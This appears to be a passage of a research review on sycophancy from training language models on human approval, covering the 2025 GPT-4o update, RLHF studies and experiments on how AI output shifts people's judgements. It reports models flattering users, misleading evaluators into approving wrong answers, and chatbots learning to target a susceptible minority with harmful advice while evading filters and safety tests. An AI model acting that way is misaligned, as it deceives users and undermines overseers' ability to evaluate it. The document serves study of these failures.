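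Users are often right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only when it is inappropriate, meaning that the model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment when the context calls for correction or doubt.

A model can win undeserved approval by exploiting a weakness that evaluators already have, as Chloe's chatbot did with its compliment, or by changing the evaluators' standards over time. Researchers could tell the two apart by asking people to rate a set of old answers again. The ratings should stay the same if the model has only exploited a weakness, but change if it has altered people's standards. The best-known studies of models trained on approval establish that they exploit evaluators' weaknesses, but none measured whether anyone's standards had changed.

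### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, its chatbot with 500 million weekly users. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

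OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

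This can happen without any fault in the primary reward. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer wins on the primary reward alone, and it still wins, by 0.71 to 0.69, if the primary reward has a weight of 0.7 and the ratings 0.3. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4 while the users' standards stay the same, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

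The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, and the small share of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

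The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and usage, which are much the same kinds of approval the new reward was meant to increase. A rise in thumbs-up ratings would show that the training had worked, but not whether the answers were better or just more flattering. The final ratings in the face experiment were a poor check for a similar reason.

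OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports a version of the update trained without the new reward, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. The accounts also differ slightly. The first describes thumbs-up data as an ordinary part of training, while the second describes an additional reward, though both may be true if earlier models used the ratings in another way. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood the new reward to be the first of its kind and thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

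The simplest explanation is that the new version exploited preferences people already had. Most users had it for only a few days, and the ratings used to train it presumably came from people using earlier versions. OpenAI says it failed to account fully for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time, but it gives no evidence that the update changed what people approved of.

### More approval without more correct answers

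In the GPT-4o case, nobody outside OpenAI could compare approval with quality. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

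The researchers trained two models, each with about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from different models. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so for programming they instead rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. This reward correlated with evaluators' judgements at 0.59, almost as well as those judgements correlated with each other (0.63). The programs' actual correctness correlated with the judgements at only 0.49.

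After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and never saw the same question twice. They earned more money for correct judgements. In the table of results, a false positive is a wrong output that an evaluator judged correct.

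| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False positives, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were correct barely more often after RLHF than before, but a developer who looked only at approval would have seen a 14-point improvement in the programming model. In the second row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The false-positive rates are the fairest comparison because Wen and colleagues calculated them only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

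Evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions in the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds compared with 540), so reduced effort does not fully explain the result. Error rates rose for most evaluators, from 71% to 90% of them depending on the task and reward. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more correct outputs, and their wrong ones misled people far less often. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, was therefore a large part of the problem.

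Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made models' outputs harder for people to judge. They summarise this as "RLHF weakens humans' ability to evaluate", but the evaluators had not changed. The same people judged each model's outputs from before and after RLHF, and they took no part in the training. RLHF exploited a fixed weakness in their judgement, and the study is the clearest evidence of such exploitation because it used real evaluators and measured correctness separately.

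The models were small even by 2024 standards, and evaluators worked under time pressure in both tasks. With an hour for each answer, they would probably have caught more errors, as the untimed readers who established the correct answers presumably did. But people who rate chatbots often don't have an hour for each answer, or a reason to take that long.

### A susceptible minority of simulated users

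The model in Wen and colleagues' study had no information about the people evaluating its outputs. A chatbot often has a lot of information about its users, so it could learn to exploit weaknesses that only some of them have. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, because repeatedly deploying such a model to real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful.

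Researchers had a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to be safe, hold short conversations with simulated users about personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics. Another language model, prompted to take the user's perspective, rated the chatbot's responses from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on them and repeated the process. When all the simulated users gave exploitable feedback, harmful behaviour increased in all four settings, often within a few rounds. The researchers found similar increases in another family of models with up to 27 billion parameters.

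They then made only some users susceptible in the conversations about personal problems. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users to make harmful choices while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The invented ratings below show why training favours this.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Rating from the 98% | Rating from the 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
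| Candid with everyone | 8 | 3 | 7.90 |
| Encouraging with everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| Encouraging only with the 2% | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

Candour earns the chatbot the highest average rating unless it can tell users apart, in which case treating the minority differently raises the average by 0.12. The gain is small, but no lower ratings offset it, because the other 98% of users never see the harmful answers.

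The descriptions of users initially made it fairly clear who was susceptible. In follow-up experiments, the chatbot also learned to treat users differently when the only visible difference between them was their favourite colour. When users' opening messages were identical, it had to rely on the rest of the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

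Harm to a small minority is easy to miss. If 2% of users are susceptible, a developer who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. The model trained with that share of susceptible users scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. This result is another reason not to rely on averages, such as those from OpenAI's A/B test.

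The experiment can't show that a chatbot changes its evaluators, because the simulated users couldn't learn. The model that rated the chatbot had fixed parameters, and it carried nothing over from one conversation to the next. In the setting about risky decisions, a simulated user could act on the chatbot's advice and then rate it differently, but the conversation ended soon afterwards. Williams and colleagues call what they observed "feedback gaming", and think "tampering" better describes deeper, more lasting influence, such as changing someone's preferences or values.

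How often this would happen with real people is also unknown. The researchers prompted the rating model to be susceptible and acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. They argue that the results matter as long as a small fraction of real users give such feedback, which seems likely. Paid raters are harder to target, because a model usually has no information about who will judge its answers and can only exploit weaknesses that many raters share.

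### How training amplifies a small bias

A preference for agreement can have a large effect on a model even if it is modest in the ratings. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a standard form of RLHF that maximises reward while penalising departures from the original model. If training finds the best solution, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

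old probability × e^(βr)

where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose that a user states a false belief, the original model agrees 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting the user. With β = 1, the model agrees about 40% of the time. With β = 2 it agrees 65% of the time, and with β = 3, 83%. The reward stays the same throughout, so this is a mathematical description of exploiting a fixed weakness. If the original model almost never agrees, there is little to amplify. Starting from 0.1%, the same reward with β = 2 raises agreement to only 0.7%.

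Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model generate several answers and picked the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the rest. Optimisation should therefore make a model less sycophantic on most of these prompts.

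In a Bradley-Terry model, the direction of the bias depends on the average log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. A few strong preferences for correction can therefore outweigh many weak preferences for agreement. Suppose p is 60% in nine out of ten pairs and 1% in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is appalling. The average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09, so the reward is higher for correction on average.

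Real preference data contain only a weak bias toward agreeable answers, according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta. They used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three datasets of human choices. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was therefore appropriate.

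The datasets differed most on false moral and interpersonal claims, where the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. How developers recruit and instruct raters therefore seems to matter, although the datasets also contain different questions. In Chatbot Arena, the source of one of Wen and colleagues' rewards, voters judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this makes rewards more sycophantic, because someone who shares the misconception in a question will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. They have not tested this idea, but it would also apply to thumbs-up ratings.

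### Other sources of sycophancy

A model can become sycophantic before it is trained on approval. Before preference training, developers train a model to predict text and then fine-tune it to imitate example conversations. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage. They measured how often the models dropped correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions and protected users' self-image when giving advice. After fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

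OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points when developers trained it with rewards that software can check. This was one of the largest increases, even though that stage involved no approval. Human preferences may still have contributed. Many of the example conversations came from larger models that had undergone preference training, so a tendency to agree could have come from their writing. Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred answers in the preference data were on average closer than the rejected ones to the models' internal representation of sycophancy.

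Part of the disagreement about origins comes from measurement. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) point out that how often a model changes its answer depends both on how strongly a user's claim moves it and on how firmly it held the answer. They measure a model's lead as ln(p) for its own answer minus ln(p) for the one the user suggests, and the "push" as how much the claim reduces that lead. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 90% and the suggested one 5%. If a user's claim changes these to 60% and 30%, the lead falls from 2.9 to 0.7, a push of 2.2, but the answer stays the same. The same push would change the answer of a model that started at 60% and 30%.

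Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models. Those that had only learned to predict text already deferred to claims in the question, and deferred more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Abandoning an answer when the user simply objected was largely absent from these models but appeared in every version with further training. Yang and colleagues found that models without further training often abandoned correct answers too, but the objections in their study could include reasons and citations, which may explain the difference.

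Models can also learn sycophancy from automated judges, which developers use in place of human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness, and some rewarded agreeing with the user. They chose 20 values likely to have this effect and trained a small model on each. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria promoted the value and 36.9% when they promoted its opposite. With randomly chosen values, promoting the value sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

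Information about the user can have a larger effect without further training. When the same researchers placed a short profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7.0 points on average. The increase varied greatly between models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The profiles and questions were synthetic, and newer models have since appeared.

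### Remedies and the evidence for them

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to expert testers and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. In the next generation of models, gpt-5-main scored 5.2 for sycophancy and gpt-5-thinking scored 4, compared with 14.5 for GPT-4o, where lower is better, according to *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results. In preliminary tests of gpt-5-main, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*. These 2025 figures are evidence of progress, but they don't show which change produced it or whether a small group of users still received worse answers.

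Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a model agrees with a false belief. They derived the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers and m₀ is the average over correcting ones. If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. In the example above, λ is 1, which cancels the reward for agreement and keeps the model at 20%. The penalty therefore doesn't reduce sycophancy that was present before preference training. It also requires software that can recognise both false beliefs and agreement with them, and a model might learn to exploit that software's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when software selected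 the best of several answers.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies on their own chatbot. Adding standard safety data helped little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the filter stopped one kind of deception, but the chatbot learned a subtler kind that the filter missed.

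Looking inside the model has not solved the problem either. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and it did little better than chance at detecting flawed programs written by their own model. A similar probe had been almost perfect at detecting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. Rewarding actual correctness worked much better, but it is only possible when software can check the answer. It also doesn't guarantee less sycophancy on matters of opinion, as the results for OLMo 3 show.

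Other proposals remain largely untested. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters, rebalancing preference data so that it doesn't reward agreement where correction is needed, and withholding user profiles when a question calls for factual correction. Yang and colleagues recommend removing sycophantic examples from the earlier stages of training. These proposals follow from the teams' measurements, but neither team trained a model to test them.

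In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could help if flattery pleases people today but disappoints them a month later, though OpenAI offers no evidence in either account that flattery has this effect. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period also reintroduces the problem of Bob and the conspiracy theories, because a system can raise long-term satisfaction by changing what satisfies people.

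## AI output that changes people's later judgements

To find out whether AI output changes people's judgement, researchers have to test that judgement again later, ideally without the AI. Few experiments have done this, and the clearest changes they found were modest and appeared within a single session. In the 1950s, psychologists began to study the similar question of whether a listener's approval could change what a speaker said.

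### Approval in conversation

Verbal conditioning is operant conditioning applied to speech. The research grew out of Greenspoon's *The reinforcing effect of two spoken sounds* (1955). Dixon (1966) describes Greenspoon's experiment in *The Effect of Response Class and Inter-Trial Activity on Verbal Operant Conditioning*. People said words in no particular order while an experimenter said "mmm-hmm" after every plural noun, and they produced more plural nouns than a control group did. Greenspoon interviewed them briefly afterwards and excluded from the analysis anyone who had noticed the connection between the sound and plural nouns.

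Verplanck (1955), in *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation*, ran the experiment in everyday conversations. His students talked for at least half an hour with each of 24 people, mostly friends and roommates, who did not know they were in an experiment. With 17 of them, the student gave no approval for the first ten minutes. For the next ten, the student agreed with or paraphrased every sentence that began with a phrase such as "I think" or "I believe", and for the last ten either disagreed with such sentences or stayed silent. The median share of opinions in what people said was 32% in the first period, 56% in the second and 33% in the third. The other seven received approval first, then silence, then approval again.

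All 24 people stated opinions in a larger share of their sentences when the student expressed approval of them, and 21 did so in a smaller share when the approval stopped. None showed signs of realising that the student was manipulating the conversation, though some became angry when the approval ended. The students decided on the spot which sentences counted as opinions, and all but one kept score by hand, so their expectations may have influenced the count.

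Verplanck measured how often people stated opinions, not which opinions they held. The rate fell quickly after approval stopped, which also suggests a trained response rather than a change in anyone's standards. A chatbot that responds warmly whenever users say what they think might likewise lead them to state opinions more often without changing their views.

### Whether the speakers noticed

Attempts to repeat Greenspoon's result had mixed success. *The operant conditioning of human motor behavior* describes a laboratory class in which most of the students who tried failed with all their participants. A replication at Harvard, *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants*, found an increase in plural nouns in 13 of 14 speakers. Twelve of the 14 had noticed the approval, and some speakers in these experiments were clearly trying to please. They gave explanations such as "I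 knew you liked cities, states, and countries, and so I said them," which would be called strategic feedback in the context of ratings. But some people learned without being able to report either the approval or the kind of word that earned it, and they behaved much like those who had noticed.

Critics argued that brief interviews missed what people knew. Dixon describes a replication by Dulany in which nobody could state the plural-noun rule, but the 11 people who thought that approval came for staying within one category of words showed the clearest increase in plural nouns. People with no theory did not differ significantly from a control group. Someone who says "apples" and hears "mmm-hmm" may mistakenly decide that the experimenter likes fruit, but will keep earning approval by continuing with "pears" and "plums", which are also plural nouns. An interviewer who listened only for the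 words "plural nouns" would have recorded this person as unaware.

Levin, another critic, found that people who reported no awareness in a short interview showed some in a longer one. According to ABAI, by 1974 the psychologist Brewer asserted that conditioning in people always works through higher mental processes. In *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, Shanks and St. John (1994) reviewed several kinds of learning experiment and concluded that unconscious learning had "not been satisfactorily established" in any of them.

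Greenspoon replied that the questions themselves might prompt people to look back over what they had said and only then work out the rule. Dixon and Oakes tried to prevent people from forming theories during the experiment by giving them a difficult colour-naming task between trials. These people learned as much as others did, but their awareness no longer significantly predicted how much they learned. Verplanck dismissed awareness as an "explanatory dead end" in *Verbal concept "Mediators" as simple operants*. He had reported that he could condition what people said about a task separately from how they performed it, but Dulany later showed that this result was a statistical artefact.

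The dispute continues in experiments with cues that people cannot consciously see. Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, found that people could learn to use such cues to win money, provided they attended to the right part of the screen. *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* found no such learning. Neither result settles what happened in the conversations, because people could hear the approval.

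The critics probably have the better case for most speakers. But even if they are right, human feedback is not much safer, because a user who has partly noticed what a chatbot responds to will also change their behaviour. If the user's theory is wrong, as it was for the 11 people in Dulany's replication, they will also give a sincere but misleading explanation of the change.

### Learning a machine's bias

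*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether people pick up errors from an AI system. Fifty people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and decided whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "sad" for 65% of new groups.

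The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "sad", it learned to answer "sad" every time. If the labels are unrelated to the pictures, a network can't do better than always answering "sad", which is right 53% of the time. When the labels were accurate apart from a bias of 3 percentage points, the network's bias was also 3 points.

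Fifty new people did the task, first alone and then with the network. On each of 300 trials they gave their own answer before they saw the network's, so they could not copy it. The share of "sad" answers still rose from 49.9% alone to 56.3% with the network, and reached 61.4% in the last of six blocks.

Three other groups of 50 saw answers from a different source, or the same answers with a false label. The table shows the percentage-point rise in each group's "sad" answers.

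| Source of the answers | Told it was an AI | Told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Other people | 2.5 | 0.9 |

All of these increases except the last were significant. People therefore learned the bias partly because of the answers themselves and partly because they believed the answers came from an AI. About 55% of the human answers were "sad", which made them less biased than the network's, so the experiment does not show that people would resist an equally large bias in another person.

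In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots in a cloud were moving right. After working with an algorithm that overstated the percentage by about 25 points, they raised their own estimates by about 2 points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. By the researchers' measures, the two algorithms had equally large effects, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. In a follow-up, 50 people used only the biased algorithm, and their estimates averaged 5 points too high.

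In both tasks, the researchers measured the change while people were still working with the AI. A third experiment, with 100 people, tested them after the AI output had stopped. Participants looked at photographs of six people of different races and sexes and chose the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw pictures of financial managers, three at a time for a second and a half. The pictures came from the image generator Stable Diffusion, which showed white men in 85% of the pictures it made for this request. Participants chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% of the time afterwards. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

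This is good evidence that AI output can change judgements people later make without it, but it covers only one session, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the changes last. Some could fade, because practice without the network seems to correct the bias. In the face task, people who worked alone chose "sad" 57% of the time in the first block and only 52% after that.

The researchers call their finding a feedback loop, but they tested only one round of it. They trained the network on one group's answers and it influenced a second group, but they didn't retrain it on the second group's answers. With retraining, the bias might have grown every round, or it might have levelled off because people could still see the faces for themselves.

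A developer could also train an AI system to steer people deliberately. Suppose a game gives people small prizes for pressing either of two buttons, and software decides when each button gives a prize. If the software is rewarded for each press of the left button, it could learn to time the prizes so that people keep pressing that button. This would be operant conditioning with software as the experimenter. It would change what people do during the game, but might not make them like the left button more.

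### Chatbots that take the user's side

Researchers can tell when people get worse at judging faces or dots because those tasks have correct answers, but a quarrel with a friend usually has none. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared people whose chatbot took their side with people whose chatbot did not. According to the summary in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, sycophantic answers can make people less willing to accept responsibility and repair a conflict, while making them trust and prefer the chatbot more.

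In live conversations, people trusted the sycophantic chatbot's performance 8% more than the other chatbot's, and its morals 9% more. In a version with hypothetical conversations, both figures were 6%. These differences did not depend significantly on participants' personality or previous use of AI.

The study matters for training because the same conversation affected how people judged both their own conduct and the chatbot. Someone who leaves convinced that a quarrel was the friend's fault will sincerely give a high rating to the chatbot that agreed. But the higher trust does not by itself show that anyone's standards changed. People may always have trusted those who agree with them, in which case the chatbot only exploited an existing weakness.

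Longer studies bear more directly on whether people's standards change. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic chatbot over several weeks. The conversations consistently made them feel good at the time, but the researchers found no increase in intellectual humility or in connection to the people in their lives, two benefits that such support typically brings when it comes from humans. If time with friends also became less satisfying, according to the title, then the chatbot had changed how people evaluated something other than itself. Their standards may have changed, so that they now judged friends against a chatbot that never objects, or the friendships themselves may have suffered.

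*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes another long study, a four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues, in which the version of the chatbot that people received had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more. The paper also cites an experiment by Komura and Nomura in which a chatbot's conversational style changed some features of the language people used to talk about themselves, but did not change most other measures. Similarly, in Verplanck's study, the listener's manner changed how people talked but did not clearly change what they thought.

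None of these experiments appears to have trained a chatbot on ratings from people it had influenced. Companies that train on user feedback may do this routinely, because the people who rate a new model have often spent months using earlier versions.

### Earlier, current or later standards

Suppose a developer could measure exactly how a system changes its users' standards. The developer would still have to decide which standards to train on. Carroll and colleagues write a person's standards as θ and the rating those standards give to an action a as R_θ(a). If θ₁ stands for the standards a person starts with and θ₂ for those they have after the system's first action, there are three natural ways to add up two ratings:

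earlier standards: R_θ₁(a₁) + R_θ₁(a₂)

current standards: R_θ₁(a₁) + R_θ₂(a₂)

later standards: R_θ₂(a₁) + R_θ₂(a₂)

In a hypothetical example, Maya shows a chatbot one short story in January and another in February, and receives the same kind of comments both times. The January comments affect what she wants from the February ones. All the ratings below are invented.

| Comments | Rating by January standards | Rating by February standards | Total, earlier | Total, current | Total, later |
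|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 7 | 7 | **14** | 14 | 14 |
| Kind but vague | 6 | 9 | 12 | **15** | 18 |
| Gushing | 1 | 10 | 2 | 11 | **20** |

Each way of scoring favours different comments. Scoring by later standards favours gushing, because it rates even the January comments by the taste that those comments created. Maya's initial disgust, a rating of 1, does not count. Carroll and colleagues describe this kind of scoring as giving the system carte blanche to influence people. They see ordinary RLHF as similar, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when any flattery or concealment has already affected them.

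Disgust lowers the ratings given under current standards, but higher ratings later can make up for this. Over two months, kind comments score higher. If the chatbot keeps commenting every month, the gushing comments overtake them in the seventh month, by 61 points to 60. More generally, Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting where standards can change only once and permanently, a system that looks far enough ahead will always change them if doing so leads to a higher average rating in the long run.

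A developer could respond by training the system to maximize only its immediate reward. This removes the incentive to influence people in ways that increase reward only later, but not in ways that increase it immediately. For example, clickbait gets more clicks at first but later makes people trust the site less. A system trained to maximize longer-term reward can learn to avoid clickbait, so neither approach is safe in every case.

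Using Maya's earlier standards seems right in her case, since it favours candour. But suppose the numbers stay the same while the first row stands for compliments and the last for detailed criticism. Maya then can't bear criticism in January but values it more than anything else by February. Using her January standards would deprive her of the comments that would have made her a better writer. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example of a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on his initial preferences would encourage those patterns even if he would have come to question them.

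A system scored by a person's earlier standards may still change those standards. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as one would make him hate it. A system scored by his earlier standards would make him a poet and keep him one, although he would then be permanently unhappy.

Carroll and colleagues also consider a much stricter rule, under which a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of standards the person could come to hold. The rule forbids gushing, which is worse than silence by Maya's January standards. But suppose silence is worth 5 a month by any standards, and someone who had learned to love gushing would rate candour at 2. Candour then breaks the rule too, although Maya would hold those standards only if the chatbot had already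 flattered her. The rule can therefore forbid good advice because of a taste that nobody has yet, which helps explain why it so often leaves a system unable to act.

### Changing someone's mind with reasons

Influencing people's judgements is not wrong in itself, because people should sometimes change their minds. A tutor or therapist who never changed anyone's mind would be of little use. Much depends on how the influence works. If Maya lowers her opinion of a travel plan because she learns that the museum is closed on Mondays, her reason bears on whether the plan is good. She can repeat it, check it and raise her opinion again if it turns out to be false.

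Conditioning does not depend on content in this way. When Verplanck's students agreed with people's opinions, people stated more opinions, whether the subject was Marxism, architecture or the pianist Liberace. The brain training that changed which faces people liked gave them no reason for the change, and no fact about the faces could have shown it to be a mistake.

Many cases lie between the two. A well-informed friend's agreement, for example, is pleasant but also some evidence that you are right. Glickman and Sharot's participants saw the AI's answers without any argument, but they had reason to expect a trained algorithm to be good at the task. The researchers therefore say that adopting its bias could be perfectly rational. Much the same kind of learning improved people's estimates when the algorithm was accurate. Whether the influence was good or bad depended on whether the algorithm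 deserved their trust, and participants were poor at judging how much each algorithm had influenced them.

A system can also mislead people by selecting which good reasons to give them. A chatbot trained on approval might learn to mention a hotel's sea view and excellent breakfast but not the building site next door. Everything it says would be true and relevant, and the user could explain their high rating. The influence should count as persuasion by good reasons only if it would also persist after the user learned what the chatbot left out.

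This partly answers which standards should count. There is a strong case for counting Maya's February taste for criticism if she acquired it by revising a story and seeing it improve, but a weak case for counting her February taste for gushing if it came only from the pleasure of hearing it. The ratings don't record how she acquired either taste, so a system trained on them alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

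Developers could ask people in advance which changes they would welcome. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot explicitly express such preferences, but one of their examples shows why they matter. For her health, Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later she asks it to help her order a burger. Her instruction deserves more weight than an ordinary old preference because she gave it in anticipation of such a request. But if her doctor has since told her that the diet was a mistake, the assistant should help her order the burger.

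## Tests for telling evaluation from trained and induced responses

Collecting more ratings can't show how much of each rating is evaluation, because different mixtures of evaluation, trained response and induced response can produce the same number, as with the four users who each rated a travel plan 8.

If E(x) is the raters' evaluation of an output x, S(x) the part they produce on purpose and I(x) the induced part, then, leaving out noise,

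signal(x) = E(x) + S(x) + I(x) = [E(x) + g(x)] + [S(x) − g(x)] + I(x)

for any function g. Points can move from one part to another without changing the total, so the ratings alone can't determine the parts. A researcher can separate them by changing something that should affect one part and leave the others alone. Several experiments described earlier did this. Sham neurofeedback cut the link between the brain and the display, the reversed rule in the face experiment changed which pattern earned money, and the check on cursor direction varied the movement while the viewer's judgement stayed the same.

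People also turn the same evaluation into different numbers. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) writes a response as R = r(H), where H is what the person feels and r is their own rule for converting it into a number. Researchers can still learn about the effect of a treatment when r differs between people, as long as those differences are unrelated to the treatment. Random assignment deals with differences that existed before the treatment, but it doesn't help if the treatment itself changes r, as months of using a chatbot might.

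### A two-by-two experiment

In a hypothetical experiment, a developer recruits people who have never used its chatbot and gives a random half of them a month's access. Before everyone rates the same travel plans, the developer tells a random half of each group that their ratings will train the model and tells the others nothing. The table shows the average ratings.

| | Never used the chatbot | Used it for a month |
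|---|---|---|
| Don't know that ratings train it | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Know that ratings train it | 5.6 | 7.1 |

The strategic part is the difference between the rows, and the effect of exposure is the difference between the columns:

strategic part = 5.6 − 5.0 = 7.1 − 6.5 = 0.6

exposure effect = 6.5 − 5.0 = 7.1 − 5.6 = 1.5

The strategic part is the same in both columns, but it could differ. If the last group had averaged 8.0, knowing about the training would have added 0.6 points for new users and 1.5 for experienced ones, perhaps because experienced users had found more that they wanted to encourage. There would then be no single strategic part to report. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, about 350 people give an 80% chance of detecting a strategic part of 0.6, but about 1,400 are needed for the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 between the two columns.

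Some of the 0.6 may not be strategic, because people who know that their ratings matter may read more carefully and notice merits they would otherwise have missed. The 0.6 may also be too low an estimate of strategic rating, because some raters in the top row will guess that their ratings train the model, and because opposing strategies cancel out in an average. If half the raters add 2 points to encourage the chatbot and the other half subtract 2 to push it to do better, the average doesn't move, although the ratings become more spread out.

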